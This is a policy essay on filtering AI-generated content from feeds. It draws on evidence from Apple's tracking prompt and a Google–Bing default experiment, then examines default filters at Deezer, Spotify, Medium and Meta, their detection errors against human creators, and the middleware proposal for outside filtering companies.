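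Both figures describe what happened, or what Facebook expected to happen, once apps had to ask. Measuring how much difference the prompt made would also require the share of people who had found the old setting. Even then, the comparison would be flawed, because the old setting did less. *MobileAppScrutinator* (2016) found that after a user turned on "Limit Ad Tracking", apps could still read the phone's advertising identifier, the number that lets advertisers recognise a device. A well-informed person might reasonably have left that setting off in 2016 and refused every prompt in 2021.

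Apple also changed the default, so an app that never asks permission to track no longer gets the identifier. *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022) found that 50.8 percent of the apps it examined contained the code library needed to read the identifier, but only 24.7 percent declared the permission that would let them ask. At least 26 percent of the apps therefore had the library but could not use it on a newer iPhone, whatever their users thought about tracking. Tracking fell after 2021 partly because people refused and partly because some apps never asked.

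Still, if more than half of people refuse something when a prompt makes them answer, their earlier failure to object was poor evidence that they didn't mind it. The same could be true of AI-generated content, but with a weaker effect, because some people enjoy AI videos and a prompt about them would offer to take those videos away. With Apple's prompt, people are deciding whether to do a company a favour, and they see no downside to refusing.

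### When people had to choose a search engine

An experiment with Google and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, suggests otherwise. It is the best available attempt to separate inertia from preference, because it compares an active choice, a paid trial and a changed default. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues recruited American desktop users through an online survey panel in spring 2024. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used, and 1,461 kept it for the full two months. Before the experiment, 96 percent used Google.

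The researchers divided the Google users at random. A control group learned how to change their bookmarks, which had no effect on their searches. The other groups did one of three things:

- The active choice group said which search engine they wanted as their default and then followed instructions for setting it.
- The switch bonus group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks. They then made the same active choice.
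- The default change group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days. After that, nobody reminded them to change back.

Asking people to choose a search engine made almost no difference. Only 1.2 percent of Google users in the active choice group switched to Bing. That is about two of the group's 149 people, so the true rate could be as high as 5 percent, which is still far below the shares of users who refused Apple's prompt. People in the group saw the setting, with instructions, and almost all kept Google. The simplest interpretation is that they preferred Google and inertia played no part.

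In the paid trial, however, 58 percent of Google users switched to Bing when offered $10. Two weeks later, with no more money on offer, 33 percent of those who had switched chose to stay with Bing. Their ratings of its overall quality had risen by more than half a standard deviation. Of the people later asked why they had stayed, 66 percent said that Bing was better than they had expected and 57 percent that they had got used to it. So the active choice had reflected people's beliefs about Bing, which many held without having used it much.

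The payments also measured how strongly people felt. Bing's share of searches rose to 31 percent when people were paid $1 to switch for two weeks, and to only 74 percent when they were paid $25. Many people were close to indifferent, but a sizeable minority would not give up Google for two weeks even for $25. A question with two possible answers hides this difference, because someone who barely prefers Google and someone who can't stand Bing give the same answer.

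Of the people offered $10 to make Bing their default for two days, 81 percent accepted. Among those who accepted, Bing's share of searches was 66 percent after a week, 60 percent after two weeks and 46 percent after two months. When people who had kept Bing were asked why, 42 percent said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort, and 38 percent said they wanted to keep it. So of every 100 people who accepted, roughly 19 stayed with Bing through inertia and 17 by preference.

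Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to all these results. They estimated that switching takes almost no effort, but that 34 percent of users are persistently inattentive, meaning they never consider the choice. If that carries over to feeds, moving TikTok's slider closer to the main screen would help less than one might expect, because the people it is meant to reach aren't looking for it. The finding may not carry over fully, because the experiment covered only desktop computers and the researchers say switching could be harder on phones.

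There are other reasons to be cautious about these results. The participants were younger and better educated than American adults in general, and people who take surveys for money may respond to small payments more than others. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had done litigation consulting for Google.

### What a prompt would show about AI filters

Apple's prompt and the search experiment both required people to choose, and the results were nearly opposite. Requiring a choice shows what people think they want, which depends on the subject, so it doesn't by itself raise or lower uptake. The closest evidence for AI-generated content is the survey in which Ipsos also put the question to every respondent, and 45 percent said yes.

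That makes it hard to believe that the 97 or 98 percent of people who leave comparable settings alone are all content with what they see. I also doubt that 45 percent would turn on a filter in practice, because the survey was about music, did not involve interrupting anyone, and found plenty of curiosity as well as a wish to filter. Considering both figures, I think most people who leave a filter off probably either don't know about it or have only a mild preference, and a compulsory question would probably bring uptake to some tens of percent.

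A platform could run a simple experiment to find out why people leave the setting unchanged. It could show a random group of users a one-tap choice between "less AI-generated content" and "no change", show a second group a notice that names the menu where the setting is, and show a third group nothing. The difference between the second and third groups in the share of users who change the setting would measure how much ignorance matters. The difference between the first and second would measure how much effort and forgetting matter. Anyone in the first group who picked "no change" would at least have seen the choice.

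The search experiment suggests going one step further, since people may not know what a feed with less AI-generated content is like. Allcott and colleagues used their model to compare three policies:

| Simulated policy | Change in Bing's market share | Effect on consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Choice screen when people install Chrome | +1.3 points | Modest gain |
| Bing as the default on every browser | +39 points | Loss of $73 per person a year |
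| Bing as the default, then a choice screen | About +15 points | Almost none |

The third policy moves many more people than a choice screen alone, without leaving those who strongly prefer Google stuck with Bing. A platform could do something similar with a feed by turning the AI filter on for everyone for a few weeks and then asking each person whether to keep it. By then, even people who had never thought about filtering would have seen their feed with and without it.

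The trial would work only if people could tell the difference. Bing looks different from Google on the first search, but a few weeks with a very mild filter would barely change how people answered the question.

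## What happens when a platform filters by default?

Deezer has kept AI-generated music out of everyone's recommendations since 2025, without asking users first. A rule like this avoids low uptake, because nobody has to find a setting. Its effect still depends on how well the platform detects AI-generated content and how much of what people see or hear comes from recommendations.

### Deezer's exclusion and its toggle

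Deezer puts a visible tag on tracks its detector identifies as fully AI-generated and leaves them out of its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists. The tracks stay on the service, and people can still search for them. According to Wendel, Deezer excluded more than 42 million tracks this way between January 2025 and August 2026.

This is stricter than an opt-out filter, since Deezer's announcement mentions no setting that would bring AI tracks back into a person's recommendations.

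The search toggle that Deezer announced in October 2026 will hide AI-generated albums and artists as well as tracks, but no launch had been reported by early December. Most users will get a moderate filter by default, and those who want a stricter one will be able to turn it on. Low uptake of the toggle would matter less than low uptake of TikTok's slider, because Deezer filters its recommendations either way.

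Deezer says the toggle will let people remove AI-generated music "completely", which is a slight overstatement. If the detector recognises 99.8 percent of such tracks, as the company estimates, it would still miss about 180 a day at the current rate of delivery. A song with a generated voice over a human guitarist may also remain, because the toggle covers only fully AI-generated music.

Money is a major reason for the exclusion. Many streaming services divide royalties in proportion to streams, as Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains, so every play of a generated track leaves a little less for everyone else. Fraudsters exploit this by uploading many generated tracks and having bots play them. Deezer withholds royalties for streams it identifies as manipulated.

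### What the gap between uploads and streams proves

Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks every day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days, but they draw only 1 to 3 percent of streams. In an April 2026 press release, which NE Herald reposted as *Shocking shift 44 pct of tracks on Deezer are AI generated*, Deezer attributes this low share to its own measures.

The gap is poor evidence for that claim, because it compares new tracks with a catalogue that goes back decades. As a made-up example, suppose that tracks from the past two years draw 10 percent of all streams, and that 30 percent of those tracks are AI-generated. If Deezer recommended AI and human tracks equally and listeners liked them equally, the AI tracks would draw 3 percent of streams, which is the top of Deezer's range, even without any exclusion. Most new tracks by unknown musicians also get few plays,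 so a fairer test would compare AI tracks with human-made tracks by equally unknown artists, uploaded in the same week.

Many of the streams also come from bots. The table combines Deezer's figures from Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer*, Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* and the company's later statements. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

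| Date | AI tracks a day | Share of deliveries | Share of streams | Fraudulent part of those streams | Share of streams left after fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | over 30,000 | 28% | about 0.5% | up to 70% | about 0.15% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 1–3% | up to 85% | 0.15–0.45% |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | 1–3% | up to 85% | 0.15–0.45% |

The last row assumes that Deezer's 2025 figure of 85 percent still holds. Deezer gives the fraud figures as "up to", so the real values in the last column could be higher. Fraud accounts for 8 percent of streams across the whole catalogue. AI-generated tracks make up roughly 0.2 to 0.5 percent of Deezer's non-fraudulent streams.

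The AI share of streams on Deezer at least doubled in a few months while the platform was excluding AI tracks from recommendations. Bots probably explain most of that increase, and the exclusion doesn't stop them because their owners choose which tracks they play. Deezer addresses bots separately through fraud detection, so the share of streams reflects the combined effect of both measures.

Deezer has not published a comparable figure from before the exclusion. According to Michigan Public (2025), Deezer removed AI-generated songs from playlists partly to find out how many people were choosing to play them. The low share therefore measures how much AI-generated music people play when nobody recommends it to them, and they might play more if Deezer recommended it.

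Other services publish little comparable data, and the closest comparison is Apple Music. In April 2026 one of its vice-presidents, Oliver Schusser, said that more than a third of the tracks delivered to it were entirely AI-generated but that they drew less than 0.5 percent of listening, according to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music*. Apple does not show listeners its AI tags, according to 9to5Mac, and it removes an AI song when most of its plays come from manipulation. That should remove much of the bot traffic, so Apple's figure is best compared with Deezer's 0.2 to 0.5 percent for genuine listening, which is about the same.

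If Apple recommends AI tracks like any others, Deezer's exclusion of them may have made little difference, and most would have gone unheard anyway. But it is unclear whether Apple does. If Apple also restricts them, the similarity is not evidence of what would happen without a filter.

Deezer could settle the question by recommending AI tracks in the normal way to a random 1 percent of its listeners for a few months and comparing what they played with what everyone else played. It could also measure how often people skip an AI track, save it or look up the artist, all of which are better signs of interest than a single play.

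Excluding AI-generated content from recommendations would probably matter more on a video platform than on a music service. Music listeners often choose a song, album or artist, whereas someone on TikTok's main feed sees almost nothing but recommendations. Low demand for AI-generated music also doesn't imply low demand for AI-generated video, given how many such videos TikTok showed Kapwing's new account. A feed that dropped every video it recognised as AI-generated would remove a large part of what its users see, and they would have few other ways to come across those videos.

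### Spotify and Medium

Spotify also has a default filter, but it depends on who the artist appears to be, not how the music was made. Since mid-September 2026, Spotify has put a badge on "AI Personas", profiles whose public identity seems to be AI-generated. According to PPC Land's *Spotify drops AI persona artists from recommendations in mid September* (2026), Spotify no longer recommends these artists unless a listener shows active interest, for example by following them.

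This spares Spotify from analysing the sound, but the rule misses a good deal. Fully generated songs under a plausible human name can still be recommended if the profile has no AI-generated portrait, and a human musician who uses a generated portrait may lose their recommendations. Spotify's reviewers also start with artists above an undisclosed audience size. That makes sense because those are the profiles people visit, but it leaves most small ones unreviewed for now.

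Spotify says it has verified more than 99 percent of the artists its users actively search for as real people. If so, few people go looking for AI personas, and the rule will mainly affect what people hear when they let Spotify choose. Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026) reports that Spotify has also removed 75 million tracks altogether as spam, though spam isn't necessarily AI-generated.

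Medium applies a similar rule to writing. It allows fully AI-generated articles but limits them to the author's own network, which mostly means followers, and bars them from the paywall through which writers earn money. The rule doesn't affect readers who have chosen to follow an author. Gao and colleagues found that rules on earnings from AI-generated content were mainly a concern of platforms for creative work and knowledge-sharing. The effect of Medium's rule on what people read is unknown, because a low view count for AI articles would have the same weakness as Deezer's share of streams.

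### Meta's penalty for missing labels

Meta's rule of December 2, 2026 differs from a default filter because it restricts AI-generated posts only when they lack a required label. Creators on Instagram and Facebook must now label realistic AI-generated images, video and audio that people could mistake for authentic recordings. When Meta detects a post without a required label, it stops recommending the post and notifies the creator. The post becomes eligible for recommendations again if the creator adds a label or wins an appeal. Cartoons, other clearly stylised work and minor AI edits are exempt.

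Instagram says that a label does not itself reduce a post's reach (Sunnetci, 2026, *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*). So if every creator complied, people could see as much AI-generated content as before, with more of it labelled. That fits Meta's general position. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, had said in October that the app does not limit content merely because it is AI-generated and that ranking should follow what each person likes (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram chief says stronger AI slop prevention is needed*).

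| Platform | What it leaves out of recommendations | How people can still come across it |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Tracks detected as fully AI-generated | By searching |
| Spotify | Artists identified as AI personas | By searching, or by following the artist |
| Medium | Fully AI-generated articles | By following the author |
| Instagram and Facebook | Realistic AI-generated posts without a label | By following the account, or in recommendations once the post has a label |

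Disclosure used to only disadvantage creators, but under the rule a creator who doesn't disclose risks losing recommendations. The risk for a single post is modest because a creator who gets caught can add the label and carry on, so waiting to be caught may still be the better choice. The penalty for repeat offenders is therefore more important. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that accounts that keep posting unlabelled AI-generated content will stop being recommended to new people.

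Meta had already tried this approach on whole profiles. Instagram introduced an optional "AI creator" label in May 2026 and later told accounts built around an AI-generated person that it would stop recommending them unless they added a new label, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*.

The December rule is only days old, so nobody can yet measure its effect. Enforcement is a worry because Instagram admits that its systems do not detect every AI-generated post. Harrison Dupré also cites earlier reviews by her publication, Futurism, which found that Meta repeatedly failed to remove realistic AI videos of child abuse. Instagram has no filter based on labels at present. If the rule leads more creators to disclose AI use, its main benefit for filtering may come later, because such a filter would then recognise more AI-generated posts.

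### Political posts and Teen Accounts

Instagram has also filtered other kinds of content by default. In February 2024 it announced that it would stop recommending political posts from accounts a user did not follow, unless the user turned the limit off. The limit did not affect posts from followed accounts. Meta's description of political content included laws, elections and social topics, so it could cover a post about a school budget as well as a campaign advert.

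The limit lasted less than a year in that form. In January 2025 Meta began recommending political posts again and moved to three levels: less, standard and more. People who got "standard" without choosing it now had a less filtered feed, and had to find the setting if they wanted something similar to the old default. Meta does not seem to have published how many people changed the setting under either version, so the case offers little evidence about what users wanted. It does show that a platform can easily withdraw a default that protects people who have never opened the settings.

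In September 2024 Instagram launched Teen Accounts, which are private by default, restrict who can send messages and limit sensitive content. Meta reported in April 2025 that 97 percent of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the restrictions.

A retention rate of 97 percent is close to the highest one could hope for, but it overstates the power of the default alone, because teenagers under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. The figure excludes those aged 16 and 17, who can change the settings themselves, and children who got an adult account by giving a false age. An AI filter for adults would have no parental lock, so fewer people might keep it.

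Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook, and researchers at New York University and Northeastern University independently tested 47 of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers and published the results in September 2025 as *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*. They found that 8 worked as promised, 9 worked with limitations, and 30 were ineffective or no longer available. Meta said the findings misrepresented how its tools work.

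The tools in that test varied widely in importance, and not all of them were part of the Teen Accounts defaults, so the 8 out of 47 figure does not measure how much protection teenagers lost. Still, the two results together suggest that a platform could truthfully report that nearly everyone has its AI filter on while the filter does very little. Outsiders would need to test what reaches people's feeds as well as count how many people kept the setting.

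### Human creators demoted by mistake

Each detection error does more harm to the person who made the work when a platform filters by default. If 2 percent of listeners turn on an opt-in filter, and they would have been as likely as anyone else to hear a song it wrongly flags, the song loses about 2 percent of its potential audience. If the platform instead stops recommending the song to anyone, the song loses fifty times as many of the listeners it would have reached through recommendations.

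*The AI Music Streaming Flood* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Deezer received nearly 75,000 AI-generated tracks a day in April 2026, or 44 percent of the total. That leaves about 95,000 tracks a day that Deezer did not classify as fully AI-generated. If it wrongly flagged one human-made track in a thousand, about 95 a day would lose their recommendations, or some 35,000 a year. At one in a hundred, about 350,000 a year would. Even the lower error rate would matter to a musician who depends on playlists to find new listeners.

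YouTube's campaign against slop has already drawn complaints of this kind. Constantin reports that the platform closed 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers in January 2026. She also reports that some creators who never show their faces say its ranking system now penalises their human-made videos. The complaint is plausible because their videos and AI-generated ones often both use narration over stock footage, but views also fall for other reasons, and creators cannot tell why theirs fell.

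Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* recounts that Meta's "Made with AI" label surprised many creators in 2024. A wrong label was mostly an embarrassment then, but under the December rule, a wrong detection can also stop a post from being recommended. A photographer in that position can ask for a review or get the reach back by declaring a real photograph to be AI-generated. If reviews are slow, some will probably make the false declaration, and the labels will become less accurate.

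Spotify notifies artists when its reviewers apply a badge, lets them appeal, and shows listeners whether the artist or Spotify made the decision, according to Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026). Notification and appeals help, but PPC Land notes that Spotify has not published its standard for appeals, how long they take, or whether a successful appeal restores recommendations. A new release depends heavily on its first weeks, so an appeal that succeeds after a month may come too late.

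A better safeguard would be two thresholds. A platform could exclude items from everyone's recommendations only when its detector is almost certain, and use a lower threshold for people who have asked for a strict filter. This would suit Deezer's design well, with the high threshold for recommendations and the lower one for the toggle. Only people who switch the toggle on have accepted some risk of losing human-made music.

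### People who like AI-generated work

Some viewers and listeners enjoy AI-generated work, and a platform that filters by default hides it from them without asking. They are hard to count from the Deezer figures, because few people discover music that a service never recommends. In the Ipsos survey, far more people were willing to try AI-generated music once than said they would skip it.

Platforms can reply that the work is still available to anyone who wants it. This answer works well for someone who already has a favourite AI musician, but less well for someone who might have liked the music and does not know what to search for. Spotify's exception for followers has the same problem, because a listener has to find an artist before Spotify will recommend them.

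An opt-out filter would answer the objection better than Deezer's exclusion does. Fans could turn it off and get recommendations as usual, as Instagram users could with its limit on political content in 2024. Fans would have to find the setting, but they would have a reason to look for it.

Mosseri's alternative is to use ranking to infer what each person likes. That would serve fans well if the signals were reliable, but a feed that relies on watch time can count people who keep watching out of suspicion as interested, which would benefit realistic fakes most.

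### Deciding for everyone what is worth seeing

A more basic objection is that platforms should not decide which kinds of work deserve an audience. Critics made a similar complaint about Instagram's limit on political posts. The complaint was especially strong there because people need to hear about elections and laws even when they have not asked to. A ban on recommending AI-generated content could also affect political satire or a campaign's illustrations, and it would most hurt people who cannot afford a film crew or a studio.

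The usual reply is that a platform already judges what is worth seeing whenever it ranks a list. A feed with no AI filter also reflects a decision to let AI-generated items compete on predicted watch time, which favours anyone who can make thousands of them cheaply. This reply is fair, but it does not justify every default. A rule about how a work was made at least restricts no subject or opinion, and creators can know in advance whether it applies to them. Instagram's limit on "social topics" had neither advantage.

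A rule should also go no further than the reason for it justifies. Deezer's concern with fraud and royalties is a more direct reason to withhold payment for bot streams than to hide a song that real people enjoy. Meta's concern with deception is a reason to require labels on realistic fakes, but not to demote a cartoon. Neither concern would justify removing AI-generated work from everyone's search results, and Deezer leaves that choice to each user.

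## Should outside companies be allowed to filter the feed?

A platform that filters AI-generated work for everyone decides how much of it users see. Even if the filter is opt-in, the platform still decides how well it works. The middleware proposal would let outside companies do some of this filtering and let each user choose between them. The proposal was designed with political speech in mind. Some of its problems are smaller for a filter based only on how a post was made, and a few are larger.

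### A few firms and public speech

In January 2020, a Stanford University programme convened scholars to study the power of companies such as Google, Facebook and Twitter, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale*. The group, led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, published its proposal that November. It was mainly concerned that a few private firms can spread political messages to a very large part of the public or bury them, and it compared this power to a loaded weapon lying on a table.

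Fukuyama told ProMarket (2020) that the danger did not depend on who ran the companies at the time. He said people who approved of how Twitter handled false claims about the 2020 election might feel differently if a conservative media empire bought it. Elon Musk bought Twitter two years later. *Improving Social Media with Middleware* (Zuckerman and Brickman, 2025) describes how Musk used his account to amplify supporters of a German far-right party.

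In *Making the Internet Safe for Democracy*, Fukuyama (2021) judged four other remedies inadequate: breaking up the companies, regulating content, letting users move their data, and tightening privacy law. Competition cases take many years, and he expected network effects to undo a break-up. In the United States, content rules would conflict with the First Amendment, which protects even false and hateful speech from government bans. Privacy rules might help the largest firms, because those firms already hold more data than any newcomer could collect.

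Under the middleware proposal, posts would stay on the platform, but competing companies would decide how to label or rank them for users who chose their service. Fukuyama told ProMarket that the aim was to give users more choice, not to block bad material.

The main advantage of outside filters for AI-generated content is that a platform would no longer have to settle on one definition. One company could hide every picture with a generated background for people who want only handmade work. Another could hide realistic fakes but still show obvious ones, such as talking cats. TikTok's slider can't offer both options, because it has one scale for everything TikTok counts as AI-generated.

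### A label, a new order or a new app

The lightest form of middleware is a labelling service, which adds notes to posts that the platform has already chosen. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) gives the example of NewsGuard, whose browser plug-in rated the credibility of more than 6,000 news sources. A similar service could mark posts as probably AI-generated. This would give users a second opinion where a platform's own labels are patchy, but they would still see the same posts. Users can filter by these labels only if the app lets them hide labelled posts, as the social network Bluesky does.

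A re-ranking service goes further by intercepting each batch of posts on its way from the platform to the user's screen. It can reorder the batch, drop posts or add others. If a quarter of the posts are AI-generated and the service detects and drops half of those, their share of the feed falls from 25 to about 14 percent. The app then has to request more posts to fill the gaps.

The platform still picks the candidate videos, though, and its ranking system keeps learning from what the user does. If the service removes a video before the user sees it, the platform may record it as neither watched nor skipped. The platform could therefore keep sending as many AI-generated videos as before, and the service would have to keep removing them.

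The most ambitious form is a full client, an outside app that replaces the platform's own. Fukuyama described the platform in this case as a "dumb pipe" that supplies posts while another company ranks and displays them. A client with access to every post could leave out accounts that mostly publish generated videos and look for human-made replacements. An app called Grayjay does part of this by showing videos from eight platforms in one feed. It also blocks YouTube's adverts, and YouTube's lawyers have sent its developer two letters demanding that it stop.

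In 2020 the Stanford group had no preferred form. By July 2021, Fukuyama had concluded that only the lighter form was politically feasible, as he wrote in *The Future of Platform Power* (2021), his contribution to a debate in the *Journal of Democracy*. He expected companies to resist a full client "tooth and nail" because it would undermine their business. For political posts, a label may be enough, since a reader who knows that a claim is disputed can judge it differently. Someone tired of AI-generated videos gains much less from a label and would need at least a re-ranking service.

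### Can a small company handle the volume?

Daphne Keller, a Stanford lawyer who once worked at Google, supports middleware but thinks its advocates have four problems to solve. Keller (2021), in *The Future of Platform Power*, first asked whether newcomers could process a platform's data remotely and match the platform's service. She called herself a cautious optimist. Fukuyama replied that nobody yet knew whether AI would let small companies do it.

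Both of them contributed to the report of a 2024 symposium, which gave a fuller answer. In that report, *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware*, Hogg, DiResta and colleagues (2024) imagined a start-up that wanted to replace X's ranking system. People post perhaps 500 million items on X each day, or nearly 6,000 a second. The start-up would have to collect them all, index them by subject and popularity, and search the index in a fraction of a second whenever a customer opened the app. Hogg and colleagues concluded that a small company could not afford this without help.

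They suggested several ways round the problem. A few large services could index the posts for many smaller ones. The outside company could also run its software on the platform's servers, which already hold the posts and indexes. That would make the platform something like a cloud-computing provider, and Hogg and colleagues doubt that any platform would pay for this unless it received a share of the revenue or the law required it. The cheapest option is to filter only the posts that the platform has already selected for a user.

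An AI filter can usually use the cheapest option. If someone scrolls past 300 videos in a day, the service has at most 300 to check, and it will already have checked the popular ones for other customers. Checking video still costs far more than checking text.

Outside companies may find it harder to get evidence that a post is AI-generated than to handle the volume of posts. A platform can read a file's C2PA manifest before discarding it, but an outside company usually receives the file without the manifest and cannot read TikTok's own watermark either. An outside filter would therefore have to rely on its own classifier, any public watermark detectors, and the labels the platform chooses to display. With equally good software, it would probably recognise fewer AI-generated items than the platform could. A law that opened platforms to outside filters could reduce this disadvantage by requiring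 platforms to pass on each post's provenance data.

### Who pays?

Keller's next concern was that middleware will not appear on a large scale unless someone can profit from it. Fukuyama largely agreed. He told ProMarket that people would probably pay for such services, but too little to support many companies. His group wanted a law requiring platforms to share their advertising revenue. Stanford HAI reported in 2021 that NewsGuard seemed to be the only middleware company rating accuracy, which Fukuyama took as a possible sign of weak demand.

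Hogg and colleagues were more hopeful about subscriptions. Their example was Block Party, which let Twitter users block large numbers of harassers at once and sold extra features. The tool found some paying customers, but it depended on Twitter's API, the interface through which outside software requests data, and Twitter could change the price of access at any time. When Twitter raised that price sharply, Block Party had to withdraw the tool.

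Fewer people would probably pay for an AI filter. If only 1 to 3 percent of people turn on a free setting, the share who would pay a monthly fee is likely to be even smaller. Advertising would bring in more money, but a filter company that received a share of it would gain from keeping people in the feed longer. Hogg and colleagues warn that middleware companies could end up competing for attention just as platforms do.

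They also discuss non-profit services funded by grants and donations, and note that several projects have depended on a billionaire, which could give that person influence over public debate. Companies that already sell AI detectors could also fund AI filters, offering them cheaply to advertise their main product. Such a company would have some interest in making AI-generated content look common, so its customers would need an independent estimate of its false positive rate.

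### The cost of moderating well

The largest platforms spend heavily on judging posts. Keller pointed out that Facebook used costly software and tens of thousands of people working in dozens of languages. A small middleware company would have to understand slang used by Kurdish militants and the meaning of shirt colours in Thai politics, and learn such things quickly when a new post spread.

An earlier project by the Internet Content Rating Association aimed to let people choose outside curators who would decide which websites their browser displayed. A parent might have combined a church's block list with a list of health sites from Planned Parenthood. The project failed because no curators came forward. Rating websites was slow, thankless work even when the web was small, and the project gave curators no way to earn money from it.

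Keller suggested a shared database in which one organisation would translate a song or explain a symbol once, and every middleware company could look up the facts and make its own decision. But she warned that facts and judgements are hard to separate, and that if the entries came from the big platforms, their views would spread to all the services that were supposed to offer an alternative. Fukuyama's answer was for platforms to keep removing pornography, graphic violence and incitement, and for middleware companies to work only on what was left.

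An AI filter suits both suggestions better than a political filter does. Whether a model generated a picture has little to do with Thai politics, and much of the evidence is factual. A shared database could record that a file once had a manifest naming an image generator, or that a certain detector gave it a score of 0.93. Each company could then apply its own definition and threshold, so strict and lenient services could use the same entry.

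Keller's worry about uniformity would remain. If every service relied on one detector, an artist whose style it misclassified as AI-generated would disappear from all of them at once. With separate detectors, the artist might have to appeal to a dozen companies, some too small to employ anyone to read appeals. Appealing once through the shared database, with the result passed on to every service, would be much less work.

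### Friends who never agreed

Keller saw no easy answer on privacy either. Users can let a middleware company read their own data, but a Facebook feed also contains posts that friends have shared with a limited group. Her example was a cousin who posts breastfeeding pictures for a few friends and writes false claims about vaccines under a private post. A company that can see the cousin's posts has sensitive data from someone who never agreed to share it, but a company that can't see them can't help with the vaccine claims.

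Fukuyama chose to keep middleware companies from seeing private posts. Keller calculated how much they would miss, using a study in which the average Facebook user had 328 friends, of whom only about 54 had public statuses. A middleware company might therefore miss the posts of more than 80 percent of a user's friends, while Facebook could rank them all. On Twitter, middleware companies would miss much less, since about 13 percent of posts were private.

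Giving outside companies access to users' data has gone badly before. Before 2018, Facebook let outside apps collect data about their users' friends. The developer of a personality quiz gathered information on 87 million people this way and passed it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Platforms have since cited privacy when blocking outside tools, sometimes with less reason. In 2020, Facebook threatened to cut off New York University researchers whose browser extension recorded the political adverts shown to volunteers, because the extension could also see posts by the volunteers' friends.

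Keller considered the usual privacy remedies and found none convincing. Asking each friend for consent would produce a stream of requests from unknown companies. Lawsuits would come only after the data had leaked. Letting Facebook inspect the middleware companies would put it in charge of its own competitors. Hogg and colleagues later proposed running the outside company's software inside the platform, so the company never receives user data. They also discuss independent certification, with strict rules for the few companies that handle private posts and looser ones for services that don't.

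The privacy of friends' posts is less of a problem when filtering AI-generated content, at least on video platforms. TikTok's main feed consists largely of public videos by strangers, which a filter can check without access to private information about their makers. On Facebook, the filter could skip private posts. Users would still see AI-generated content in private posts from friends and family, but that is probably not what anyone would install the filter to avoid.

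Outside filtering also affects the user's own privacy, because a company that checks every video before it is shown learns what the user watches and when. A detector that ran on the user's phone would avoid this, though the best detectors may be too large or too slow for a phone.

### Separate realities

The most common objection to middleware is that it would divide the public. If people can choose who ranks their feed, supporters of a conspiracy theory will choose a service that promotes it. Fukuyama told ProMarket that many people had raised this objection with him, and he accepted that this would probably happen. But he argued that the theory would then stay in a small corner of the internet, whereas a large platform could spread it to tens of millions of people.

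Several contributors to the *Journal of Democracy* debate thought this answer was too simple. Donovan (2021), writing with Robert Faris, supported giving users more control but thought Fukuyama defined the problem too narrowly. In his reply, Fukuyama quoted their charge that he had effectively dismissed the threat from people who use open forums to manipulate debate and harass minorities. He answered that neither governments nor companies could legitimately suppress legal speech.

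Hogg and colleagues take the objection more seriously. Unlike a platform's warning label, which reaches everyone, a middleware company's warning reaches only its customers, and trust in fact-checkers already differs by political party. They suggest measuring whether each service connects people across political divides or drives them apart, and using the results to issue warnings or certificates, or to choose a default. They admit that nobody has an obvious right to decide what the measure should contain.

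Most of this does not apply to a filter that sorts by origin, because such a filter does not let users avoid opinions they dislike. A socialist and a conservative who both hide AI-generated videos still see each other's arguments, as long as a person filmed or wrote them.

Filtering out AI-generated posts could still have a political effect if one side used generated images more than the other. Suppose a feed has 100 posts from each of two parties, and 30 of one party's posts and 10 of the other's are AI-generated. A filter that recognises half of the AI-generated posts would leave 85 posts from the first party and 95 from the second, so the first party's share would fall from 50 to 47 percent. The party could reverse this small shift by using photographs instead. A dishonest service could do more damage by applying its AI test strictly to one party and leniently to the other, which customers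 would find hard to notice.

A filter can also hide useful posts about fakes. When a fake video of a politician spreads, journalists often show part of it to explain why it is false. A detector may flag their report along with the original. If the filter hides both, the user may first hear of the video from a friend who believes it.

Filtering one person's feed also doesn't protect the people whom a fake depicts. Hogg and colleagues argue that hiding an abusive post from its target does little good while everyone else can read it. Similarly, a filter on her own phone doesn't help a woman whose face appears in a generated sex video. She needs the platform to remove the video for everyone, which is a reason to keep that duty with the platform even if outside companies take over ranking.

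### What the law allows

In the United States, an outside company that filters a feed without permission risks a lawsuit. Facebook sued Power Ventures, which let people read several social networks in one place, under a federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Hogg and colleagues say Facebook won little money but kept the case going for nearly a decade, and Power Ventures did not survive it. A filter that has to get past a digital lock to check a video could also run into trouble under a copyright law that forbids breaking such locks.

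*Zuckerman v. Meta* was an attempt to remove this threat. In 2021 a British developer, Louis Barclay, withdrew a browser extension called Unfollow Everything after Facebook sent him a legal warning. The extension let people automatically unfollow all their friends, groups and pages, which in effect emptied the news feed. Ethan Zuckerman, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wanted to release a new version. Before he released it, the Knight First Amendment Institute sued Meta on his behalf on May 1, 2024.

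The case relied on a part of Section 230 that protects people who make tools for blocking unwanted material. The 1996 law is best known for protecting platforms from liability for what their users post. Zuckerman asked the court to declare that Section 230 covered his extension or, failing that, that the extension broke neither Meta's terms nor the hacking laws. The Knight Institute's *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc* records that the court dismissed the case without prejudice on November 22, 2024, so he may sue again. The judge had said he could return once the tool existed. Zuckerman and Brickman wrote in December 2025 that their lab was working on the tool and that Meta had made this difficult. The institute still listed the case as concluded in November 2026, so the legal question remains open.

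Even if Zuckerman had won, he would only have been protected from being sued. Meta could still have changed its code to break the extension. Some newer laws are therefore designed to make platforms cooperate.

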